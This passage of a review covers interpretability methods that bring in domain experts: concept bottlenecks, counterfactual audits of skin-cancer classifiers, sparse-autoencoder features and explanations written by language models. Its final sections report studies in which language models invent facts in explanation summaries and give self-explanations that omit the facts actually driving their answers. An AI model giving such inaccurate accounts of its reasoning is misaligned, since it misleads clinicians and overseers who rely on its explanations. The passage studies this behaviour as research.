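Ten concept labels for each of 36,369 knee cases come to more than 360,000 labels. Koh and colleagues argue that labeling concepts may add little work when a doctor has to look at each image anyway, but few teams have a collection labeled this way. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get concept labels without experts, or with very little of their time.

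The most common substitute uses a language model to propose the concepts and a vision-language model, which learned from images paired with text, to score each image for them. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, turns images and sentences into lists of numbers so that an image's list is close to those of sentences that describe it. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can ask a language model what distinguishes apples from pears, receive "the object is round", and use the closeness of each photograph's list to that sentence's list as the concept value. Other systems ask the vision-language model directly whether the object is round.

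Language models sometimes propose concepts that no photograph can show, such as the taste of a food, and vision-language models make mistakes when they score images. Debole and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the resulting concepts can be much less accurate than those from models trained on expert labels, even though the final predictions are often just as good. A developer who checks only the final accuracy would miss these errors, but a dermatologist would notice if the model reported a pigment network on a lesion that had none.

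Knab and colleagues separate the step of choosing and defining the concepts from the step of learning to detect them in the data. Experts can do the first, which may take an afternoon, and leave most of the second to software.

#### Bottlenecks fitted after training

Developers can also add a bottleneck to a finished model. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start with CLIP's image encoder. Their method finds recurring patterns in the encoder's numbers, and a language model that also accepts images suggests a name for each pattern from the pictures in which it is strongest. The method then selects a set of named concepts that can together rebuild the encoder's numbers for an image, I:

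$$I\approx w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_mc_m$$

Each c is the list of numbers that CLIP produces for a concept's name, and each w is that concept's value in the image. Most of the w values are zero. The method discards whatever the sum does not reproduce, and a linear predictor computes the output from the rest.

Across 11 image-classification tasks, this model averaged 86.97% accuracy, against 87.38% for a linear classifier that used the encoder's numbers directly. On skin tumours, the only task close to this report's examples, the model reached 81.39% and the linear classifier 83.18%.

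A model can come this close to the original's accuracy even if its concept names mean nothing. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a "linearity problem" that causes recent models to bypass the bottleneck entirely. For example, suppose an encoder produces two numbers, a and b, and the concept scores are a + b for "round" and a − b for "orange". A linear predictor can recover a as half the sum of the scores and b as half their difference, then classify the image as if there were no concepts. It would do equally well if the scores were called "heavy" and "sweet". To fix this, the paper inserts a non-linear layer after the concept scores.

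#### A few labels from an expert

Debole and colleagues combine a vision-language model with a small number of expert labels. They assume that the model may score individual concepts badly but still place similar images close together. Their method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that estimates a value from known values nearby and also reports how uncertain the estimate is. The influence of a labelled image on a new one depends on the distance d between their lists of numbers:

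$$\text{influence}\propto\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The method learns the length ρ from the data. At a distance of ρ, the exponential is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.01. An expert's label for one lesion therefore informs the estimates for similar lesions, while the estimate for an unusual lesion stays uncertain. Developers can use this uncertainty to decide which concepts the expert should label next.

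On several datasets, the method predicted concepts more accurately than models guided only by a vision-language model, even when experts had labelled as little as 1% of the data. For the knee collection, 1% would be about 364 X-rays, which a radiologist could realistically label. Whether the method would work there depends on how the vision-language model represents the X-rays. If it represents knees with and without small spurs the same way, the method can't learn to tell them apart from a few hundred labels.

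### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A bottleneck model assumes that once the concept values are known, the image adds no information about the output. Knab and colleagues trace the conflict between accuracy and interpretability to this assumption. If the list of concepts lacks something relevant, accuracy falls. Developers can recover accuracy by adding concepts or using a more complex predictor, but either change makes the model harder for an expert to follow.

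*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in current models. It compared "hard" bottleneck models, which pass only a yes or no for each concept to the predictor, with "soft" ones, which pass richer values. A hard version of the knee model would turn 0.9 into 1 and 0.2 into 0. All the models used the same type of image network.

| Dataset | Concepts per class | Hard models | Soft models | No bottleneck |
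|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

For birds, the bottleneck now barely reduces accuracy. But a model can fail when the list of concepts is incomplete, as with PartImageNet, which has photographs of 158 classes of object but labels for only 40 parts. The hard models identified the parts with 98% accuracy and still got about nine in ten objects wrong. Identifying the parts more accurately would not have helped, since even a predictor given the correct answer for every part reached only about 12% accuracy on the objects.

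The soft models' accuracy of 71% to 75% is therefore suspicious. Knowing only which of the 40 parts are present can't produce such accuracy, so the values must have carried other information, and Alshami and colleagues did measure more leakage in the soft models. An expert who read "wheel: 0.83" would not know that the second decimal place might help identify the type of vehicle.

A long list of concepts can also be incomplete. Pascal-Part has four concepts per class, yet every bottleneck model was less accurate than the network without a bottleneck. Many of its parts occur in several classes, so knowing that an animal has a head, four legs and a tail is not enough to tell whether it is a dog or a horse.

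#### Side channels

Some developers accept that the list of concepts is incomplete and add a side channel, a second route from the input to the output that bypasses the concepts. This can recover the lost accuracy. But Koh and colleagues warn that it interferes with interventions, because the side channel may also carry information about a concept that the expert corrects.

In the knee example, the concepts gave a score of −0.1 before the clinician's correction. Suppose a side channel adds −1.5, partly because it also responds to the appearance of a wide joint space. The total is −1.6, a probability of 0.17. When the clinician sets narrowing to 1, the concepts' score rises to 2.3 as before, but the side channel still adds −1.5, so the probability reaches only 0.69 instead of 0.91. Part of the original mistake remains in the total, even though the clinician has corrected the only value for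 narrowing on the screen.

A side channel also makes errors harder to locate. If the concept values and their weights look right but the output is wrong, the fault must be in the unnamed part of the model. Koh and colleagues suggest penalising the side channel during training so that it doesn't duplicate the existing concepts. Developers could also report how much of each output came through the side channel, so that a clinician knows when the named concepts explain little of it.

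#### Finding what is missing

A team can test its list of concepts before training an encoder. The developer trains only the predictor, using the expert's concept labels, and measures its accuracy on new cases. If the result is poor, as it was for PartImageNet, the list or the predictor needs work, and a better encoder won't solve the problem.

The expert can then help find the gap. Koh and colleagues describe earlier work in which online workers looked at pairs of examples and said what distinguished them, and their answers became new concepts. The developer could similarly show a radiologist two knee X-rays with identical values for all ten concepts but different grades, and ask what differs. The radiologist may name a finding that is missing from the list. If the radiologist sees no difference, one of the grades may be wrong.

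## Having experts name what a model responds to

TCAV and concept bottleneck models start from a list of terms, so a team that tests a skin-cancer model only for pigment networks and rulers won't learn that the model's output also depends on how pink the photograph is. Alternatively, software can first show what changes the model's output or activates one of its parts, and experts can then put the results into words.

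### Showing dermatologists what changes a classifier's output

In the most thorough example, from dermatology, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers to learn how each distinguishes melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. Their paper, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, was published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

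Two of the five classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. ModelDerm is an academic model, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known classifier whose developers reported "dermatologist-level" performance. SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winning entry in a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 clinic photographs that were new to all of them.

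For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained two generative models, one on dermatoscope images and one on ordinary photographs, to alter an image of a lesion until the classifier's output changed. Each of the ten generative models took between a week and a month to train on a graphics processor.

The training balances three demands:

- The altered image must look real. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
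- The classifier must give the altered image the score that the developer asked for, such as one between 0.9 and 1.
- The generator must be able to turn the altered image back into roughly the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

DeGrave and colleagues set the weight of the third demand by eye, lowering it from 100 in the original method to 3 so that people could see the differences. The pictures therefore show the direction of a change better than they show the smallest change that would have been enough.

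They also corrected a flaw in the earlier method. Its discriminator compared a "malignant" counterfactual only with real images that received a similar score. If many of those images contained a ruler but the classifier ignored rulers, the generator would still learn to add them to make its images look typical, and a dermatologist would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them. The new discriminator compares each counterfactual with real images of every score, so adding a ruler helps the generator only if the ruler changes the classifier's output.

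The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The dermatologists compared these versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the dermatologists won't mistake the blur for something the classifier uses.

Screening for visible flaws left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 ordinary photographs, which made 960 pairs across five classifiers. Two board-certified dermatologists judged the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version had the malignant score. They said which version looked more like a melanoma, then listed how the two differed.

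For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist typed descriptions in their own words. DeGrave and colleagues then grouped these into a list. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one entry about skin grooves. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or type something new. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

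### What the dermatologists found

Some of the differences match what dermatologists look for. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. It usually went with the malignant score, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it had never trained on. DeepDerm and the two apps also responded to atypical pigment networks. SIIM-ISIC responded most to a blue-white veil, a recognised sign of melanoma.

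Other differences lay outside the lesion, and DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that establishes them as signs dermatologists commonly use:

| Property of the photograph | Score it went with |
|---|---|
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
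| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| A pinker image | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in ordinary photographs |

Deciding which of these are shortcuts takes medical knowledge. Brown spots can reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is, but a pink tint probably comes from the lighting or the camera. Roxana Daneshjou, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that a classifier had incorrectly linked hairiness to melanoma.

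Darker surrounding skin is the most worrying entry. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. If the classifier responds to skin tone, it may raise false alarms for patients with dark skin. But the generative models could not separate skin tone from dim lighting, so the dermatologists could see that the skin looked darker but could not tell which of the two was the cause.

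DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about colour without a generative model. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection by a fixed formula and ran each classifier again. DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign scores and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as the dermatologists' annotations had suggested. The largest average shift was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence for the effect of colour, but most of the other properties have no such confirmation because no existing technique could reliably add a pigment network, for example, without changing the rest of the image.

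The audit can also explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as a melanoma partly because the surrounding skin had no prominent grooves. A developer and a dermatologist could predict from this that Scanoma will misclassify benign lesions more often when the surrounding skin is smooth, and then measure its errors on photographs of such lesions.

Agreement with the dermatologists was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma's outputs matched their judgements about which version looked malignant most often, yet other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

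How often a property appears in the annotations does not measure how strongly it affects the output. A dermatologist may overlook a faint change that alters the score a lot, and a plaster will rarely be annotated if few photographs contain one. DeGrave and colleagues also acknowledge that people may fail to notice or describe patterns peculiar to a model, even when they can type whatever they like.

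### The classifier's pattern or the generator's

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such audits use one black box to explain another. When a generator darkens a lesion, the change may reflect what the classifier uses, or only what the generator has learned to draw.

Kelly and colleagues' alternative needs no generator. It takes an image that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased. It then identifies a minimal set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough to produce that label, and shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixels' values, step by step, until the output changes. In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images, the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods.

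However, the altered patch may not look like anything a doctor recognises. Kelly and colleagues consider this acceptable, because an audit should reveal that a meaningless smudge can change the model's answer from "healthy" to "tumour". That is useful to a developer, but a radiologist can't say much about the smudge beyond where it is, so the method is better suited to finding a model's weak points than to naming what it responds to.

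In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder generated images can be to recognise than real ones. They started from random images and adjusted them over 8,192 steps to maximise a model's score for one of nine kinds of bowel tissue. Four pathologists then classified real and generated images. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 on the real images and 0.31 on the generated ones. Pathologists would therefore often have given different names to the same picture of what the model responds to. The dermatology audit altered real photographs instead of starting from random images, which probably made its images easier to describe.

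The choice of experts also matters. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar audit at Google across eight prediction tasks, which changed one visual property at a time. One model estimated haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from photographs of the front of the eye. Thicker eyeliner lowered its estimate. Women wear make-up more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin, so the model was probably responding to a sign of sex rather than of anaemia.

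Google's reviewers included social scientists as well as clinicians. They sorted the findings into four groups: known associations, associations in the literature that need more statistical work, new associations worth investigating, and associations that probably reflect bias in the data. For example, a pale eyelid margin was associated with higher estimates of blood sugar, which is consistent with earlier research linking diabetes to disease of the eyelid glands. Lang and Cole-Lewis stress that these images suggest hypotheses but do not establish causes.

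### Finding features inside a model

A counterfactual shows how changing an image affects the output, but not which parts of the model are involved. To find out, developers can look for patterns in the model's activations and ask experts to name them. One difficulty is that a single activation may respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting a list of activations as a longer list that is mostly zeros. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, applied one to a pathology model that describes each patch of tissue with 768 numbers. Their autoencoder turns these into 3,840 features and then tries to rebuild the original 768:

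$$h=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(z-b_d)+b_e\bigr),\qquad \hat z=W_d\,h+b_d$$

Here z is the original list, h is the list of features, and ẑ is the rebuilt version. The matrices W and the constants b are what the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert\hat z-z\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second adds up the feature values, so training pushes the autoencoder to use few features, and λ sets the weight of this term.

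Suppose a model describes a patch with two numbers, (2, 2), and the autoencoder has learned three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the patch from 2 units each of the first and second features, for a total of 4, or from about 2.8 units of the third feature alone, which training penalizes less. If the third feature is strong mainly where the tissue has folded over, a pathologist can name it "tissue fold", although neither of the model's two numbers means that.

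To name a feature, an expert usually looks at the images in which it is strongest. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found that this was often not enough, because a tissue image shows so much at once. Their system, PICASSO, learned about 10,000 features from more than 120 million image patches covering 32 types of cancer. It uses a generative model to redraw a patch with one feature strengthened. When they strengthened one such feature, the patch filled with lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, and pathologists could immediately name the feature. The redrawn patch also depends on the generative model, so the objection to using one black box to explain another applies here too.

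Laboratory technicians may be better than pathologists at naming some features. Witte and colleagues had two versions of each of 8,141 tissue samples, prepared or scanned in different ways. They trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart and noted which features it relied on most. When they set these features to zero, a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return worked better on images from other sources. A technician might recognise such a feature as a scanner's colour cast when a pathologist would see only ordinary tissue.

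Whether the names are useful can depend on how few of them an explanation uses. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) explained classifiers of tissue slides with a large bank of pathology terms. Explanations that spread importance over all the terms recovered known tissue structures no better than chance, while those limited to a few terms recovered many of those structures.

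Experts might be able to name a model's neurons directly, without an autoencoder, if two findings also hold for models that read skin or tissue images. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that single neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026), Anthropic reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

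### Searching a network by typing a word

A network may have thousands of neurons, too many for an expert to examine one at a time. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) do most of the naming with a second model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers.

SemanticLens first collects the images that activate a neuron most and crops each one to the part that matters. The second model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of about 30 such lists represents the neuron. To search for a ruler, the user types the word, and the software looks for the neuron k with the highest value of

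$$s(\vartheta_{\text{ruler}},\vartheta_k)-s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}},\vartheta_k)$$

Here each ϑ is a list of numbers from the second model, and s is the cosine similarity between two lists. The second term subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty text. For example, a neuron that scores 0.31 for "ruler" and 0.22 for the empty text has a match of 0.09. A neuron that scores 0.33 and 0.30 has a weaker match of 0.03, despite its higher score for "ruler".

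To audit a model with SemanticLens, the user lists valid concepts and known shortcuts. The tool compares every neuron with both lists and calculates how much each contributes to the model's decisions. A neuron that matches neither list may represent something nobody expected, so a person should look at the images that activate it. Dreyer and colleagues found such neurons for palm trees and watermarks in a model that recognises oxen.

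They also audited a melanoma classifier. They took the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, a guide to checking a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. They found neurons for a blue-white veil and irregular streaks, which a dermatologist would want the model to use. They also found one for measurement scales, which the model used slightly more for melanoma, and others for red skin and blue plasters, which counted strongly towards "not melanoma".

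The influence of these neurons was hard to remove even after they had been named. Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, but the model remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still cut its accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. Other neurons presumably carried the same information. Only retraining on images with artificial artefacts substantially reduced the sensitivity.

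The names are also only as accurate as the second model. For skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on images of them. If that version confuses a pigment network with a network of vessels, SemanticLens will misname the neuron, and the search result won't reveal the mistake. Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures of how clear a neuron's meaning is with the judgements of more than 200 online workers, but those workers looked at everyday images. A dermatologist would still have to check the names that matter.

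### When specialists check the names

In much of this work, one model writes the names and another checks them. In a typical example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to pick a feature's true description from five candidates. *MedSAE* (2025) lists a chest X-ray feature that a language model named "severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". That name combines three findings, and a radiologist would want to know which of them activates the feature. The name predicted the feature's activity with 82% accuracy, but the paper still calls for checks by medical experts.

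In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe an autoencoder for models that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from 48 hours of intensive-care records. Each feature specifies the measurements and hours involved. This is closer to how a clinician describes an episode than a score for a single blood test is. A language model named the features, and four clinicians rated 30 of the names. The average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, although the clinicians agreed little on individual names. The high averages show that the names were plausible, but not that they accurately described what the features respond to.

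*Histoscope* addresses a more basic question, whether a feature has a single meaning at all. The software labelled features of a pathology model as having one meaning or several, based on how closely each was tied to one diagnosis. Two pathologists then judged the features without seeing the labels. They confirmed all 50 that the software had labelled as having one meaning, but they also found a single meaning in 32 of the 38 it had labelled as mixed. The software mislabelled these mostly because the same tissue structure occurs in several diagnoses. A developer who relied on the software would have discarded many features that a pathologist could have named.

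A stricter test is to remove the named features and see whether the model's output changes. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) applied this test to a model that grades prostate cancer. Gleason grading assigns tumour tissue to pattern 3, 4 or 5 according to the shape and arrangement of its glands. The researchers adjusted an autoencoder using 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes. This gave names to 69 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features.

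| Named features removed | Change in the amount of tissue assigned to that pattern |
|---|---|
| Pattern 3 (16 features) | −97.6% |
| Pattern 4 (34 features) | −48.7% |
| Pattern 5 (20 features) | −89.9% |

On a subset of 100 slides, removing random sets of equally active unnamed features had much smaller effects, from a fall of 15% to a rise of 31%. The model therefore relies on the named features. But it still makes about half of its pattern 4 assignments without them, so a pathologist who looks only at the named features will miss part of the evidence the model uses.

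Some names also fit badly. For each feature, Zafeiriou and colleagues checked which of the structures marked by pathologists was most overrepresented where the feature was active. That structure matched the name for all 16 features named after well-formed glands, but for only one of the five named after comedonecrosis, or dead tissue inside the tumour. Comedonecrosis often occurs beside other structures of pattern 5, and the autoencoder had not separated them.

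The names in this study came from existing outlines, and training changed the features to fit them. The developer gets names that pathologists already use but loses some of the advantage of starting from the model, because a feature that matches none of the outlined structures stays unnamed even if it matters to the grade.

### Features of proteins and genomes

Biologists have the same problem with models of proteins and DNA, which learn from sequences of letters rather than images. Databases of expert annotations can supply many of the names. *InterPLM* (2024) describes features of a protein model that match known annotations. If such a feature is active on a protein that lacks the annotation, the database may be incomplete. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* compares features from Evo 2, a model of genomes, with 15 known biologically relevant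 features.

The databases lack names for many of the patterns that models respond to. As of 2025, the main collection of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Some features in InterPLM are coherent but match no annotation. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, some features picked out parts of the protein that biologists already know make it stable in heat, while others picked out parts that nobody had linked to stability. Experts had to interpret these features by hand, and laboratory tests would be needed to show whether the newly identified parts affect stability.

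Experts sometimes already have a word for a surprising feature. PICASSO linked mutations in EGFR, a lung-cancer gene, to "hobnailing", in which cells bulge from a surface like the heads of nails. The link was new, but pathologists already had the term, so they could discuss the finding at once and look for hobnailing in other patients.

### Patterns that have no name

Patterns are harder to name when experts can't describe them in the words they have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself.

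Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions, similar to those in TCAV, that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from a worse one. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another network chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it.

Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and solved new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They had learned to anticipate some of AlphaZero's moves from examples, without anyone naming the concepts.

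This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on ordinary positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Players were also scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard in chess, because AlphaZero is demonstrably stronger than the players. In medicine, a doctor who learned to anticipate a model's output could just as easily be learning its shortcuts.

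In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for such patterns. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise.

To demonstrate the idea, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the lists of numbers that represent those words. One word made the model follow instructions about the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied.

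Both demonstrations used concepts that people already understood, so they show that a developer can teach a model a new word, but not that a person can learn a machine's concept through one. The person and the model may also attach different meanings to the word. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and others found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that affected the model like the new word but that, to people, seemed unrelated to it.

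Another objection is that a new word may be of no use once the model is replaced. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same activations when training starts from different random numbers. In their own system, five of the six tissue structures were about equally easy to detect across seven training runs, but pathologists' outlines had guided every run. Experts can't provide such guidance for a feature they can't describe, so the developer should check that the feature reappears when the model is retrained before dermatologists learn a word for it.

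As with any other term, experts who learn the word would also have to apply it to the same images. The five dermatologists in the study described earlier agreed on structureless brown areas barely more often than they would have by chance, even though dermatologists have long had a name for them.

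## Explanations written by language models

Language models write fluently in the vocabulary of most professions, and developers use them for two kinds of explanation. A summary turns another model's attributions into prose, for example by rewriting a list of Shapley values as a paragraph for a doctor. A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own answer, such as the clinical reasons it gives for a diagnosis. Developers can check a summary against the attributions, but they have no such record for a self-explanation, so they have to change the question and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

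### Turning attributions into prose

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested summaries in which five language models explained unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law-school admission. Each prompt described the data, explained Shapley values and listed the person's details beside the averages for people with a favourable decision. It then gave the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three inputs with the largest Shapley values, followed by instructions on content and style.

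For one loan applicant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the requested term of 48 months counted most against the application, since approved applicants averaged about 18 months. It listed the checking-account balance as the second factor against the application and added that the applicant's credit history had helped.

To check the summaries, Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract the value, direction (for or against the person) and rank that each summary gave for each input. They then compared these with the prompt. The method comes from *How good is my story?* (2024), where the extraction step detected every summary that the researchers had deliberately scrambled.

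| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

When a summary got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, 86% of the time it presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never reported this or two similarly surprising effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 reported them correctly in 80% to 94% of cases.

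Such errors are especially harmful to a team checking whether a model relies on shortcuts. A credit specialist who read that having no checking account lowered the predicted risk would ask why, and might discover a flaw in the data. If the summary wrongly says that it raised the risk, the statement seems sensible and the specialist has no reason to ask.

The language models also invented facts. Some students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few. It also mentioned health in 28% of its summaries for students in poorer health, and nearly half of these mentions attributed the outcome to health, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health.

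Leaving such unused details out of the prompt almost eliminated the mentions of health, but it increased the number of cases with invented job-offer values from 6 to 20 out of 38. A developer who changes the prompt to fix one error therefore has to check for the others again.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a way to correct a language model's explanations automatically. In its example, a draft about a student gives the value for going out as 5 instead of 4, reverses the effect of weekend drinking and swaps the ranks of two inputs. One language model extracts such statements from the draft, and ordinary code compares them with the Shapley values and lists the errors. The language model that wrote the draft then revises it. In the best set-up, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful summaries by 90%.

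This check can't verify the reasons a summary gives, because Shapley values don't contain reasons. A summary may correctly report that a long loan raised the predicted risk, then add that long loans are risky because borrowers lose their jobs. The value, direction and rank would all pass the check, but the stated cause would be the language model's guess. He and Martens also assume that the attributions are faithful to the predictive model, and rewriting the attributions can't ensure that.

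Fluent explanations may not help anyone predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, explained three small language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. A separate language model then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the attribution more fluently, the gain was only about 2 points. A plain sentence that quotes the evidence may therefore be more useful to a developer and an expert than a fluent paragraph.

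### Testing a self-explanation one fact at a time

A language model can write a plausible explanation of its answer that has little to do with how it reached that answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by comparing the facts that change a model's answer with the facts its explanations cite.

A second language model lists the separate facts in a patient vignette and writes new versions, each with one fact removed or changed. The tested model answers every version many times, because its answers vary. The effect of a fact is the difference between the two sets of answers, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

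$$\text{effect}=\sum_y P'(y)\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

Here P(y) is the share of runs with answer y for the original vignette, and P′(y) is the share after the change. If the answers stay the same, the effect is 0.

Suppose an invented vignette describes a man with chest pain, and the model must diagnose either a heart attack or a panic attack. It diagnoses a heart attack in 80% of runs.

| Fact removed | Runs that then choose "heart attack" | Effect | Explanations that cite the fact |
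|---|---|---|---|
| Pain spreads to the left arm | 50% | 0.22 | 90% |
| He smokes | 75% | 0.01 | 80% |
| He has a history of anxiety | 95% | 0.09 | 10% |

The explanations are right about the arm pain, but they exaggerate the effect of smoking and rarely mention anxiety, even though anxiety makes the model less likely to diagnose a heart attack. A clinician who read them would not know that the model might miss heart attacks in anxious patients.

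The faithfulness score is the correlation between the last two columns, which is 0.23 here. If the explanations cited anxiety in 80% of runs and smoking in 10%, the score would be 0.87.

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from medical licensing exams, removing facts rather than changing them. They used a statistical model to pool information across questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.34 and 0.30. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is uncertain.

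One question asked the models to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most, with an effect of 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They all cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. GPT-4o also had a low score on this question, but one of its largest effects was only 0.04, and a low correlation is weak evidence about an explanation's quality when no single fact matters much.

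### What removing the cited evidence can show

The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. Two studies have tested faithfulness in newer models by removing whatever the explanation cites.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. The models had to quote the question in each step of their explanations. When the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 questions, in which 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

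These low figures don't prove that the other reasons were false. In one of Bolla and colleagues' cases, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini answered as if the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. Removing the jaw and palate findings left the answer unchanged, while removing the heart defect changed it. But a doctor who relied on all three findings might also keep the diagnosis without one or two of them.

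Cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach correct answers through shortcuts. Redundant evidence could also explain the difference, since an easy question may contain several clues that point to the same answer.

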